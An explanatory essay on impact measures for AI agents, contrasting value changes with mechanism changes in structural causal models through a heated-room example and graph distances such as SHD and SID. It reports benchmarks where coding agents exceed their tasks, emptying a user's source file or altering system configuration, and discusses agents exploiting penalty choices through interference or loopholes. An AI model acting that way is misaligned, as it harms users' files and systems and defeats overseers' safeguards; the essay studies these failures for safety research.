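# When an action changes a value and when it changes a mechanism: how structural impact depends on the world model

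## What is the difference between changing a value and changing a mechanism?

Structural impact is the effect an action has on how an environment works, as opposed to its effect on the environment's current state. Opening a window on a cold morning cools a room, while rewiring the room's heater also changes how the room will respond to future weather. Researchers who want artificial agents to do their tasks without disrupting their surroundings therefore have some reason to treat the rewiring as more serious. A structure-based impact measure would build that judgement into the agent as a penalty that grows with the changes it makes to how the environment works.

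To apply the penalty, an agent has to classify its own actions as value changes or mechanism changes. It can only do this within its world model, its internal description of the environment, which consists of variables and the rules that connect them. An action is a value change if it gives variables new values but leaves every rule the same. It is a mechanism change if at least one variable then responds differently to its direct causes. The distinction is sharp within any single model, but it is much less clear whether it also exists in the environment itself.

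### Impact measures

Designers want impact measures because they cannot list everything an agent ought to leave alone. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its reward covers only the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would then have to consider the electrical sockets, the walls and so on. Recent agents also cause harm that nobody asked for. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave frontier coding agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, 150 benign programming tasks. On average the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but completed only 37.0% without a particular harm that the benchmark tests for, such as emptying a user's source file so that a script would not merge it twice. These figures don't show how often agents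 cause harm in general, because the benchmark contains only tasks on which some weaker agent had already done the harm. A longer checklist might not have helped much, if *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) is right that rubrics written before an attempt often miss unrequested side effects. With a general penalty on disturbance, the designer would not need a list. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the usual justification that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a reasonable first guess is that a large, unrequested change is harmful.

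An impact measure has two parts, a baseline and a measure of deviation from it. The baseline is a state of the world that serves as the standard of non-interference, and the deviation is the distance between that state and the actual one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

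where r is the reward for the task, s the actual state, a the action, s′ the baseline state, d the deviation, and β a number that sets how heavily deviation counts. Subtracting a penalty is gentler than forbidding change outright. An agent with the right β will walk round a vase when the detour costs little, yet still break eggs when its task is an omelette. For the baseline, designers have tried the state in which the agent started, the state that would have come about had the agent never acted, and the state that would have come about had it skipped only its latest action. This last one, the stepwise inaction baseline, was still in use in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025). For the deviation, Krakovna and colleagues average, over all possible states, how much harder each one has become to reach. A rival measure, attainable utility,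 asks how far the action has altered the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

### Structural causal models

A baseline such as "what would have happened had the agent done nothing" is a counterfactual, so an agent that uses one needs a model that can answer counterfactual questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model can be used to predict the effects of interventions and evaluate counterfactual claims, as well as to determine which variables are statistically associated.

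*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses structural causal models in a standard form that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from its direct causes (its "parents") and a noise term, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. No variable may help to determine itself, directly or indirectly. The model also has a probability distribution over the noise terms, which Everitt and colleagues assume are independent of one another. Together with the equations, this distribution fixes a probability for every combination of values. A causal graph shows the model's structure, with an arrow from each direct cause to the variable it helps to determine. A variable with no incoming arrow is a root variable, and its value depends only on its noise term.

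"Direct" here means direct in the model. A cold morning turns on a heater through a sensor, a switch and a current, but if none of these is a variable in the model, the morning temperature is a direct cause of the heater's state.

The mechanism of a variable is the equation that fixes it given its direct causes or, in a probabilistic model, its conditional distribution given them. What makes it reasonable to speak of separate mechanisms is an assumption called modularity: one of them can change while the rest carry on as before. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Discovery from Changes*, express it through the way the model's overall distribution factorises. If paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of variable Vᵢ, then

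P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) · P(v₂ | pa₂) · … · P(vₙ | paₙ)

and a mechanism change at one variable swaps that variable's factor for a new one and leaves every other factor alone. It follows that such a change can shift the probabilities of that variable and of those downstream of it in the graph, and of nothing else.

An intervention is a local change of this kind that comes from outside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* states that interventions have no essential connection with human action, so a gust of wind that blows a window open can count as one, just as a person opening it can. Everitt and colleagues define both hard and soft interventions. A hard intervention, do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x, so X no longer depends on its direct causes. A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different function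 of the same direct causes and the same noise, so X still responds to those causes, but in a different way.

### The heated room

Let M be the temperature of a room in the morning, H the state of its heater and E the temperature in the evening. This morning M is 18 degrees. The heater is on if the morning is colder than 20, and a running heater adds five degrees by evening:

M = U, where the noise term U is 18 today

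H = 1 if M < 20, otherwise 0

E = M + 5H

Without intervention, the heater is on and the room reaches 23 degrees. M is the only root variable, with arrows from M to H, from M to E and from H to E. H and E have no noise, which keeps the arithmetic exact.

An agent in the room can do one of three things. It can open a window, which lowers M to 15. The heater's rule still gives H = 1, and the evening's rule gives E = 15 + 5 = 20. It can turn the heater's dial from 20 to 16. Now 18 degrees no longer counts as cold, so the heater stays off and E is 18. Or it can reverse the heater so that it cools the room, and then E is 18 − 5 = 13.

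| Act | M | H | E | Equation that the act replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1 | 23 | none |
| Open the window | 15 | 1 | 20 | none |
| Turn the dial from 20 to 16 | 18 | 0 | 18 | H: on if M < 16 |
| Reverse the heater | 18 | 1 | 13 | E = M − 5H |

The window act is a value change. M and E take new values, but H and E depend on their direct causes as they did before. The other two acts are mechanism changes, and both are soft interventions. Turning the dial makes H a new function of M, and reversing the heater makes E a new function of M and H.

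Classifying the open window as a value change depends on a convention that not everyone follows. Tian and Pearl count fixing a variable at a value as a special case of mechanism change, and *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) treats a root variable's own distribution as one of the model's mechanisms. Under that broader usage, a spell of colder mornings already gives M a new mechanism. The narrower usage, which counts only changes in how a variable responds to its direct causes, is better for sorting an agent's actions. A root variable has no direct causes to respond to differently, and the open window can enter the model as a new value of the noise term U. The broader usage would also leave almost no actions classed as value changes, since any act has to enter the model somewhere. A hard intervention on a variable that has direct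 causes is a mechanism change under either usage. For example, pulling the heater's plug holds H at 0 however cold the morning is.

An ordinary impact measure that uses only the evening's temperature does not distinguish a changed value from a changed mechanism. If the agent had done nothing, the evening temperature would have been 23 degrees. Measured as the distance in degrees from that baseline, the window scores 3, the dial 5 and the reversal 10. The mechanism changes score highest only because of the numbers in this example. If the air outside had been colder and the window had brought M down to 13, the evening temperature would have been 13 + 5 = 18, and the window would have scored the same as the dial.

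The result is worse when the baseline is the starting state. The room begins at 18 degrees, so its ordinary warming now counts as a deviation of 5, and the agent can bring the score to zero by turning the dial. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference. In their example, an agent with this baseline takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it, because eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state. In the room, the agent interferes by changing a mechanism, and the penalty gives it an incentive to do so.

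Opening the window and turning the dial have different effects the next day. Suppose the window is shut again and the new morning is also at 18 degrees. The room with the old dial setting warms to 23, and the room with the new one stays at 18. A mechanism change alters a schedule of responses, and any one day shows only one entry in it. Some entries may stay the same. On a morning of 22 degrees, the heater is off under all the rules, so an agent could turn the dial and reverse the heater without changing any value that day. On a morning of 14 degrees, the room would reach 19 by evening at either dial setting, but the reversed heater would bring it down to 9.

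Coding agents change both values and mechanisms, at least on an everyday description of a computer. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents for steps beyond what the task required, including edits to unrelated files and needless changes to the environment in which programs run, such as installing packages or altering the system configuration. The paper does not divide its categories into values and mechanisms, but an edited file has new contents, while an altered configuration can change how the machine responds to later commands. Someone cleaning up afterwards would probably want to know about the configuration first. The rate of environment changes ranged from zero for one agent on code-writing tasks to a highlighted figure of 53%, though the models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest.

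An observer also can't always tell from a record of events whether a mechanism has changed. Suppose a logbook lists only the heater's state and the evening temperature. The heater is on throughout two weeks, and evenings reach 15 degrees in the week with 10-degree mornings and 23 in the week with 18-degree mornings. A reader of the logbook might well suspect that someone had fitted a stronger heater, although the equations are the same and only the morning temperature M, which the logbook omits, has changed. *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization* (2024) draws the corresponding distinction for data that arrive over time. At a regression change point, the average outcome for given values of the observed predictors shifts. At a causal change point, the mechanism itself shifts. A regression change can occur without a causal one. The paper calls the causal notion arguably the more fundamental,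 and a sign of a more drastic shift in the process behind the data. Although this claim is about statistics rather than harm, it resembles the intuition behind structure-based measures.

### The dial as a variable

All these verdicts hold in a model with three variables and two fixed numbers, but another modeller could have built a different one. For example, a modeller who thought that an open window leaks heat all day would want the window to affect E directly as well as through M. The dial is harder to classify. It counts as part of a mechanism because 20 is a constant in the equation for H, and a model can represent a change to a constant only as a different equation. But 20 is also the position of a knob on the wall, which anyone in the room can read just as they can read the thermometer.

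Researchers noticed this kind of problem early on with impact measures based on distances between states. Amodei and colleagues remarked that the choice of representation could determine whether a spinning fan is a constant environment or a constantly changing one. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that an agent has to compute both its baseline and its deviation in its own world model, which is imperfect and open to revision. They found very little work on the consequences. Philosophers of causation face the related question of what makes a causal model an apt representation of a situation. McDonald addresses it directly in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*.

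The difference matters for a structure-based measure because the agent receives an extra penalty for one kind of change. Suppose the modeller adds the dial's setting to the model as a fourth variable, D, and lets the heater be on whenever M is below D. The room is the same, and so is the act of turning the knob from 20 to 16. Does that act still count as changing a mechanism?

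## How could an impact measure count changes to mechanisms?

A penalty is a number, so a designer who wants to penalize an agent for changing mechanisms has to decide how much a new dial setting counts relative to a reversed heater or a pulled plug. Causal modeling researchers already have several ways to measure how far apart two models are. A designer could use any of them as the deviation in an impact penalty, comparing the agent's model of the room before an action with its model afterwards.

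### Two locks on a door

The main reason to count mechanism changes is that most of the situations they affect have not come up yet. *Systems with Switching Causal Relations* (Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a door that two locks hold shut. Opening either lock alone leaves the door shut, so a comparison with what would otherwise have happened shows no effect. But only one lock then holds the door. The paper describes this as a change in the "meta-causal state", roughly the pattern of which variables currently influence which, and how.

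To write the example as equations, let P be 1 if someone pushes the door, L be 1 if the second lock is closed and D be 1 if the door opens, and leave the first lock out of the model. While the first lock is closed, D = 0 whatever P and L are. Opening it replaces this equation with D = P(1 − L). D is still 0 because the second lock is closed, but it now has two direct causes where it had none. The equation changes only because the model leaves out the first lock. If both locks were variables, opening one would change the value of a variable and replace no equation, so the lock raises the same difficulty as the dial.

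Measures based on values can also detect changes to mechanisms. Krakovna and colleagues compare simulated futures from the actual state and the baseline state, assuming the agent does nothing more. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that leaves a front door open on its way to the shops, so that the wind later knocks over a vase. With simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, but only if the simulation includes the wind. Similarly, it would be penalized for the unlocked door only if the simulation included someone who tries the second lock. Attainable utility is closer to a structural measure because a changed mechanism often changes what an agent could achieve, but this measure covers only the goals on the designer's list.

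A structural penalty would apply to the open door even on a still day. If the agent forecasts well, this is mostly a drawback, because the agent is penalized for many changes that never do any harm. The case for counting structural changes is therefore strongest where forecasts are poor or stop too soon.

### Counting affected variables

An early proposal for low-impact agents was to minimise the number of variables the agent causally affects. On an 18-degree morning in the heated room, opening the window changes the values of M and E, and turning the dial changes those of H and E, so each act scores 2. Reversing the heater changes only the value of E, so it scores 1 and counts as the mildest of the three. On a 22-degree morning, turning the dial and reversing the heater both score 0. The proposal also fails in very detailed models, where almost every act affects almost every variable.

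Armstrong and Levinstein suggested a more graded version. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes their measure as the sum of differences in a large number of variables, relative to a baseline in which the agent does nothing. The measure depends on how much each variable has changed, but it still includes only changes in values.

When an act replaces one equation, the number of affected variables can grow with the length of the causal chain, but the number of changed mechanisms stays at one because, by modularity, the other equations stay the same. This is not always an advantage, because a new rule for one heater would count the same as a new rule for a power station that supplies a whole city if the model gives each of them one equation.

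### Three scores

The simplest structural score counts the equations that an action replaces. The closest published measure is probably the Mechanism Shift Score in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, which counts the conditional distributions that change between pairs of environments. The paper uses this score to recover a causal graph from data. If only a few mechanisms change between environments, the true graph is very likely to have the lowest count, given enough environments. A wrong graph usually has a higher count on the same data, so even this simple score depends on having the right arrows in the graph.

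The other two scores compare graphs. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) describes the structural Hamming distance (SHD), which counts the pairs of variables whose connection differs between two graphs. An arrow adds 1 if it is present in only one graph or points the opposite way in the other.

Peters and Bühlmann thought SHD a poor guide to whether a graph is any use for predicting interventions. In an example with five variables, they compare a true graph with two faulty estimates. One has an extra arrow and the other has a reversed arrow, so both are at an SHD of 1. The extra arrow causes no wrong predictions, but the reversed one causes eight. Their own score, the structural intervention distance (SID), counts these wrong predictions. For each ordered pair of variables X and Y, it asks whether someone who relied on the second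 graph would correctly work out how setting X affects Y. The calculation uses the formula

P(y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(y | x, pa) · P(pa)

where the sum runs over the values pa of X's direct causes. If the second graph makes Y itself a direct cause of X, the predicted effect is zero. A pair adds 1 to the SID if this procedure, with the direct causes read off the second graph, can give a wrong answer about a system that follows the first. In 20,000 simulated pairs of graphs with linear equations, the SID exactly matched the number of wrongly calculated effects.

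The SID can serve as an impact measure if its first graph is the one before the act and its second is the one after. Pulling the heater's plug, for example, removes the arrow from M to H. Someone who used the new graph to estimate effects in the old room would get two of the six ordered pairs of variables wrong. Because H has no direct causes in the new graph, they would estimate the heater's effect on the evening by simply comparing evenings with the heater on and off. But in the old room the heater ran only after cold mornings, so this comparison makes the heater look weaker than it was. They would also wrongly conclude that switching on the heater makes the morning colder.

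| Act | Variables affected at 18 degrees | Equations replaced | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the window | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn the dial from 20 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse the heater | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull the plug | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Plug the heater back in | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Turning the dial replaces an equation but removes no arrow, because the heater still depends on the morning temperature. Reversing the heater also leaves the arrows unchanged, so both graph scores are the same for these two acts as for doing nothing. An act can raise the SID only by altering an arrow, and it can alter an arrow only by replacing an equation. The equation count therefore misses the fewest changes, but it is 1 for everything in the table except the open window.

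The last two rows of the table show a more serious problem with the SID. Pulling the plug scores 2 and putting it back scores 0, although both acts change the same arrow. Peters and Bühlmann prove that the SID is zero exactly when the second graph contains every arrow of the first, however many others it adds. This makes sense for judging an estimated graph, since with enough data an unnecessary arrow doesn't harm the predictions. In an impact measure, it would let an agent add any number of arrows and still score 0. Opening the first of the two locks adds two arrows to the door and scores 0, though it is the kind of act that made counting structure attractive.

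Swapping the two graphs would instead give pulling the plug a penalty of 0. Peters and Bühlmann suggest averaging the two directions when neither graph is the reference, which gives 1 for each of the two plug acts. But *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) presents three graphs for which this average violates the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two graphs is never greater than the total distance through a third. An agent penalized for each step separately could then sometimes reduce its total penalty by splitting one change into two.

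### Comparing outcomes

Although the SID is about interventions, it is calculated only from the arrows, not from the effects of interventions. *A Ladder of Causal Distances* (Peyrard and West, 2020) shows what this leaves out, using two models in which a daily dose of a drug affects life expectancy. Life expectancy rises with the dose in one model and falls in the other, a reversal like the heater's. The models support opposite policies, but the SHD and SID between them are both 0 because their arrows are the same.

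An alternative, the interventional distance, compares the outcomes themselves. To compute it, we choose a variable, set it to some value in both models, measure how far apart the resulting distributions are, and average over many such choices. In a small version for the heated room, we set the morning temperature to 14, 18 and 22 degrees in turn and average the size of the change that each act makes to the evening temperature. Turning the dial changes the evening temperature only at 18 degrees, by 5 degrees, so its average is about 1.7. Pulling the plug lowers the evening temperature by 5 degrees on each of the two colder mornings, for an average of 3.3, and reversing the heater lowers it by 10 on each, for an average of 6.7. Opening the window scores 0, because fixing the morning temperature overrides it. This ranking seems the most sensible so far.

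However, the scores depend on which mornings are chosen. If the mornings are 17, 18 and 19 degrees, turning the dial and pulling the plug both score 5, and if every morning is 20 degrees or above, all the acts score 0. Peyrard and West allow for weights on the interventions, but for an impact measure someone has to choose those weights by judging which future situations matter. That requires some forecasting, even if the designer used structure to avoid it.

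The full interventional distance also includes the case of no intervention, where the open window counts because the temperature that evening reaches 20 degrees instead of 23. *SCMD* (2025) proposes a similar distance, which responds to changes in noise as well as in equations and arrows. Neither distance separates value changes from mechanism changes unless the designer restricts it to interventions that fix the root variables, as in the small version above.

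An omitted variable can also undermine the comparison. Peyrard and West give two models with the same graph and observed distribution that both omit a common cause. The outcomes of intervening on that cause can be arbitrarily far apart. A low score is therefore reassuring only about the variables in the model.

No published impact measure appears to penalise an agent for the number of mechanisms it changes. The measures that Lindner and colleagues reviewed in 2021 rely on states, reachability or attainable value. Amodei and colleagues did consider penalising empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its future state, which depends on how the environment responds to the agent. But according to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, they also noted that minimising it directly could create perverse incentives, because empowerment does not correspond to the agent's actual impact.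 Researchers designed the equation count, SHD and SID for recovering causal graphs from data, so there is little evidence about how an agent would behave under a penalty based on them.

### When every intervention replaces an equation

All these structural scores rely on a convention about what counts as replacing an equation. Even do(X = x), which only sets a value, replaces the equation for X. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) likewise defines fixing a variable as replacing its conditional distribution. Cohen (2022) writes in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* that intervention "is fundamentally about changing mechanisms". Taken literally, this makes every action a mechanism change, so a structural penalty would not distinguish actions that change mechanisms from those that only set values.

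Suppose someone switches the heater on by hand on a 22-degree morning. In the one-day model this is do(H = 1), and pulling the plug is do(H = 0). Both remove the arrow from M to H, and all three structural scores treat them alike. But the next day, the heater switched on by hand will follow its dial again, and the unplugged one will not.

An impact measure could count only lasting replacements of mechanisms. The designer can give each day its own copy of the variables, with the same equations every day, so that H₁ is the heater's state today and H₂ its state tomorrow. Switching the heater on by hand then replaces only the equation for H₁, while pulling the plug replaces the equations for H₁ and every later copy until somebody plugs the heater in again. Mishra and colleagues define an inverse for each such intervention, called unfixing, which restores the variable's original distribution and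 its original direct causes. An agent that opens the front door and shuts it behind itself has in effect fixed a variable and then unfixed it, so it would receive no penalty. The designer still has to decide how long a replacement must last before it counts, since a plug can be out for a night or for a year.

The open window incurs no penalty under the convention already adopted, that setting a root variable does not count. But an agent could then leave the window open all winter without any structural penalty, even though every morning would be colder. The convention also does not apply to the heater, because H is not a root.

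A third option is to make the agent's action a variable. Let A be 1 if someone presses the heater's switch and 0 otherwise, and let the heater be on if M < 20 or A = 1. Pressing the switch then changes the value of A, but the rule by which H responds to M and A stays the same. The modeller has to include A from the start, because Mishra and colleagues treat adding a variable to a model as a kind of intervention. Adding A only when the agent acted would therefore count as a structural change.

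It is hard to know where to stop adding values to A. It could also have values for turning the dial, reversing the heater and pulling the plug, and with long enough equations for H and E, all of these would become value changes with a structural score of 0. Cohen reaches a similar position from physics. In his framework, an action transforms the state of the world, and then a process runs and produces an outcome. Since the present state determines the outcome, it must also determine which mechanisms are active. His example is a robot that rearranges dominoes before pushing one of them. Removing a domino changes the physical state, but it also changes how the later dominoes respond when the earlier ones fall. Cohen can call the removal a mechanism change because he separates the time when the robot acts from the time when the dominoes fall.

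Mishra and colleagues build the distinction into the model instead. They give every ordinary variable an extra parent, a mechanism variable, whose value determines which equation or distribution applies. An intervention on H is then "object-level", and an intervention on H's mechanism variable is "mechanism-level", so a structural penalty could apply only to mechanism-level interventions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses the same construction for structural causal models, and notes that the construction assumes a well-specified procedure for measuring and setting both kinds of variable. For the heated room, someone must therefore first decide whether the knob on the wall sets an ordinary variable or a mechanism variable.

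## Can every mechanism change be rewritten as a value change?

If the model includes the dial's setting as a variable, turning the dial changes a value rather than a mechanism. A modeller can rewrite any mechanism change as a value change in this way, by adding a variable that determines which equation applies. Conversely, removing a variable turns changes in its value into changes in the equations for the variables it affected. The number of mechanisms an act changes therefore depends on the model as well as the act, and two models that predict the same temperatures can differ on which act is more serious.

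### Adding a variable

In the three-variable model of the heated room, turning the dial replaces the rule "on if M < 20" with "on if M < 16". To rewrite this, the modeller adds a variable S with two possible values, "old" and "new", and puts both rules into one equation:

H = 1 if S is "old" and M < 20, or if S is "new" and M < 16; otherwise H = 0

Turning the dial now changes S from "old" to "new". The heater depends on M and S through the same equation before and after the turn, and every predicted temperature is the same as in the original model.

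*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) gives a general form of this recipe. Its "context variables" describe the circumstances in which someone observes a system, and a context variable can switch another variable between mechanism A and mechanism B. The paper is about working out causal graphs from several datasets at once, and its simplest example is a trial in which a coin flip decides who gets a drug and who gets a placebo. A statistician can keep the two groups as separate datasets, in which the outcome has different distributions, or pool the same data and add a column for who got the drug. In the pooled data, the outcome depends on the added variable, and that dependence is the evidence that the drug works. Methods that test for independence only within each dataset would miss it.

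The idea goes back at least to the "force variables" that Pearl introduced in 1993 to represent hard interventions. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, uses a similar "regime indicator". For the heater, this would be a variable F that is 0 when someone forces the heater off, 1 when someone forces it on, and ∅ when the heater follows its ordinary rule. Pulling the plug then changes F from ∅ to 0. Dawid credits Pearl with pioneering such variables and finds it unclear why Pearl largely abandoned them so quickly.

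Mechanism variables serve the same purpose, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also uses them for decisions. A decision's mechanism variable holds the decision rule, the function from what an agent observes to what it chooses.

A modeller can therefore reduce the structural score of any finite list of acts to 0. For each variable, the modeller adds one selector like S, whose values label all the equations that acts on the list would install for that variable. A model with n variables needs at most n selectors. Each act then changes only the values of selectors, so SHD and SID are also 0.

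However, combining two models without cycles can produce a model with one. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* gives the example of a car, whose engine drives the wheels when the car goes uphill but is driven by them when it goes downhill. The usual definition of a structural causal model excludes cycles, so in such cases the modeller needs either a more permissive definition, which the paper adopts, or separate copies of the variables for successive moments.

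A critic might also object that S isn't really a variable. According to *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013), a regime indicator has "the logical status of a parameter, rather than a random variable". It has no probability distribution of its own and only specifies which distribution holds for the other variables. Changing S would then still be a mechanism change. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, however, treats context variables as random.

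The objection seems fair for S, which records only that somebody turned the dial. It is much weaker for D, the dial's visible setting, which can have its own causes, such as a tenant who feels the cold. D also replaces the list of rules with a single rule, "on if M < D", which covers settings nobody has tried yet.

The rule "on if M < D" also doesn't determine which variable is the parameter. Fixing the dial at 20 gives a rule for the morning temperature (on below 20), and fixing the morning temperature at 18 gives a rule for the dial (on above 18). A designer could label D a mechanism variable so that changing it still incurs a penalty, but could label M one on the same formal grounds. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* states that the line between a system and its context "is a choice of the modeler" and not an objective property of nature.

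### Removing a variable

Marginalising out a variable means removing it from the model and absorbing its influence into the remaining equations. To marginalise out the morning temperature M, the modeller substitutes its value wherever it occurs. This morning M is 18, which leaves

H = 1

E = 18 + 5H

Opening the window lowers the morning temperature, which is no longer in the model, to 15 degrees. The evening's equation becomes E = 15 + 5H, so the evening reaches 20 degrees instead of 23 with the heater on, and 15 instead of 18 with it off. E responds differently to its only direct cause, so opening the window is a mechanism change.

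Turning the dial from 20 to 16, by contrast, changes H from 1 to 0 without changing a mechanism. This model omits temperature and, with it, the heater's rule that depended on temperature, so H has no direct causes. The act therefore gives a root variable a new value, which doesn't count as a mechanism change under the convention adopted earlier.

No experiment on the heater and the evening temperature would reveal a mistake in the smaller model, because marginalising preserves the effects of interventions on the variables that remain. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) shows that this holds if the removed part gives a unique output for every input, a condition that models without cycles always meet. For example, both models predict an evening of 18 degrees if someone forces the heater off this morning.

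If mornings vary, the modeller averages over them:

P(e | do(H = h)) = Σ P(m) · P(e | m, h)

where the sum runs over the morning temperatures m. Suppose half the mornings are at 14 degrees and half at 18. If the heater is always on, evenings average 21 degrees. If an agent then leaves the window open all winter and makes every morning three degrees colder, they average 18. Only P(m) has changed, but without M in the model this appears as a new distribution for E given H. Removing M also leaves H and E with a shared source of noise, since M affects both, so the noise terms are no longer independent.

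Modellers routinely marginalise out variables. Hammond and colleagues point out that summing over the noise terms of a structural causal model gives an ordinary probabilistic causal model. Anyone who uses conditional distributions instead of exact equations can therefore be seen as having marginalised out many small causes.

The window's score of 1 depends on where the modeller puts the three-degree drop. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, describe "structure-preserving" interventions, which can act on a variable's noise term while leaving its dependence on its direct causes alone. A modeller could write E = 5H + N, where the noise term N is 18 today, and say that the window changes N to 15. The window would then score 0 here too. Reversing the heater can be rewritten in the same way. In the three-variable model, the modeller could write E = M + 5NH, where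 N is 1, and say that the reversal changes N to −1. If changes in noise never counted, a modeller could give any act a score of 0 without adding a named variable. It is therefore better to count a change in the noise of a variable that has direct causes, because the change alters the variable's distribution given those causes.

### Four models of the same room

The reversal still needs a variable of its own. Let W be 1 if the heater's wiring makes it heat the room and −1 if it makes it cool the room. *Discovering Agents* has almost the same act as an example of a changed mechanism, a heater altered so that it cools a room while the thermostat carries on as before. With W and the dial's setting D added, the model is

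M = U, where U is 18 today

D = 20

W = 1

H = 1 if M < D, otherwise 0

E = M + 5WH

Each act now changes the value of one root variable. The window lowers M to 15, turning the dial lowers D to 16, and reversing the heater changes W to −1. This table counts the replaced equations in this model and in three smaller ones, excluding replacements at root variables.

| Variables in the model | Open the window | Turn the dial | Reverse the heater |
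|---|---|---|---|
| H, E | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M, H, E | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M, D, H, E | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M, D, W, H, E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four models predict the same evening temperature for each act, but the two smallest rank opening the window and turning the dial in opposite orders. Suppose an agent must bring the evening temperature below 21 degrees and is penalized for each equation it replaces. With only H and E in its world model, it would turn the dial. With M added, it would open the window. With all five variables, it could reverse the heater without penalty, even though a structure-based measure should surely discourage that act most.

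Adding detail to the model can raise the score as well as lower it. The dial's score rises from 0 to 1 when the modeller adds M, because the heater then has a direct cause and therefore a rule that the dial can change. The score falls back to 0 when the modeller adds D.

Leaving out a variable in the middle of a causal chain instead combines the mechanisms on either side of it into one. Willig and colleagues note that dropping Y from a chain in which X affects Y and Y affects Z produces a direct arrow from X to Z. Similarly, a model with only M and E needs a single equation for the evening, E = M + 5 if M < 20 and E = M otherwise. Turning the dial and reversing the heater both replace this equation, so an agent that did both would score 1 in this model and 2 in the model with the heater.

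### Very detailed and very coarse models

A modeller could keep adding variables until the model was a complete physical description of the room. No agent can change the laws of physics, so every action would then change only the physical state, and the structural score would always be 0.

The same is true of the Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A complete state of the heated room would include the position of the dial and the wiring of the heater as well as the temperature. The transition function already covers rooms in which the heater cools, so it does not change when the agent reverses the heater. If an agent's world model is a Markov decision process with complete states, a structure-based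 penalty never applies to its actions.

Willig and colleagues start from a process of this kind, with one transition function that also covers the agents' actions. Causal variables enter only when someone summarises the states, and the summary can contain apparent changes of mechanism even though the transition function is fixed. In their example, a person's stress level runs from 0 to 1 and feeds back on itself, so that low levels die down and levels above about a half build up. With their equations, a level of 0.3 falls to about 0.03 at the next step. If an outside stressor of strength 0.6 acts for that one step, the level instead rises to about 0.74, then to about 0.96 a step later, after the stressor has gone. The equations stay the same throughout, so this is a value change. But someone who recorded only whether stress was dying down or building up would see what looked like a lasting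 change in how the person works.

The example also shows a limit of selectors. A modeller could add one with the values "dying down" and "building up", but nobody could set it without also changing the stress level, and Willig and colleagues call such an intervention ill-defined. They prove that a selector is adequate if the system's own dynamics never switch it. Otherwise, setting the selector may not correspond to anything that could happen in the underlying process. A model of stress should include the stress level itself instead of a selector.

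A modeller can also remove every mechanism change without a complete description. Janzing and Garrido Mejia imagine a box with knobs and measuring instruments on the front. A modeller could treat the knob positions as the only variables anybody can intervene on, and study only their effects on the readings. A model of the room would then have knobs for the window, the dial and the wiring, and every act would be a value change. They call this a "cheap" solution because it avoids the hard questions about causation by giving up on a causal understanding of what happens inside the box. A biologist who adopted it would talk about experimental conditions but never about interactions between genes. Because it leaves out the inner workings of things, it is an odd foundation for an impact measure meant to protect them.

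In the coarsest models, almost every act is a mechanism change. In the model with only H and E, anything that affects the evening temperature other than through the heater replaces the equation for E. Lighting a candle, drawing the curtains and knocking down an outside wall all score 1. A spell of sunshine also scores 1, even though no agent is involved. A structural penalty in this model is therefore close to a penalty on affecting the evening temperature by any means other than switching the heater.

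The coarsest possible model, in which E is the only variable, is an exception. E has no direct causes in that model, so every act scores 0. Under the broader usage, which also counts changes to root variables, every act that affects the evening would score 1, so neither usage distinguishes the reversed heater from the candle.

A structure-based measure can therefore distinguish between acts only when the modeller includes some of the relevant causes and leaves others out. It penalises the acts that work through the omitted causes.

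### Reasons to prefer one model

The two constructions prove that the structural score depends on more than the act itself. The score can still be meaningful, just as a car's speed is meaningful although it depends on a frame of reference. Speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road, and the designer of a structure-based measure needs a similar shared reference.

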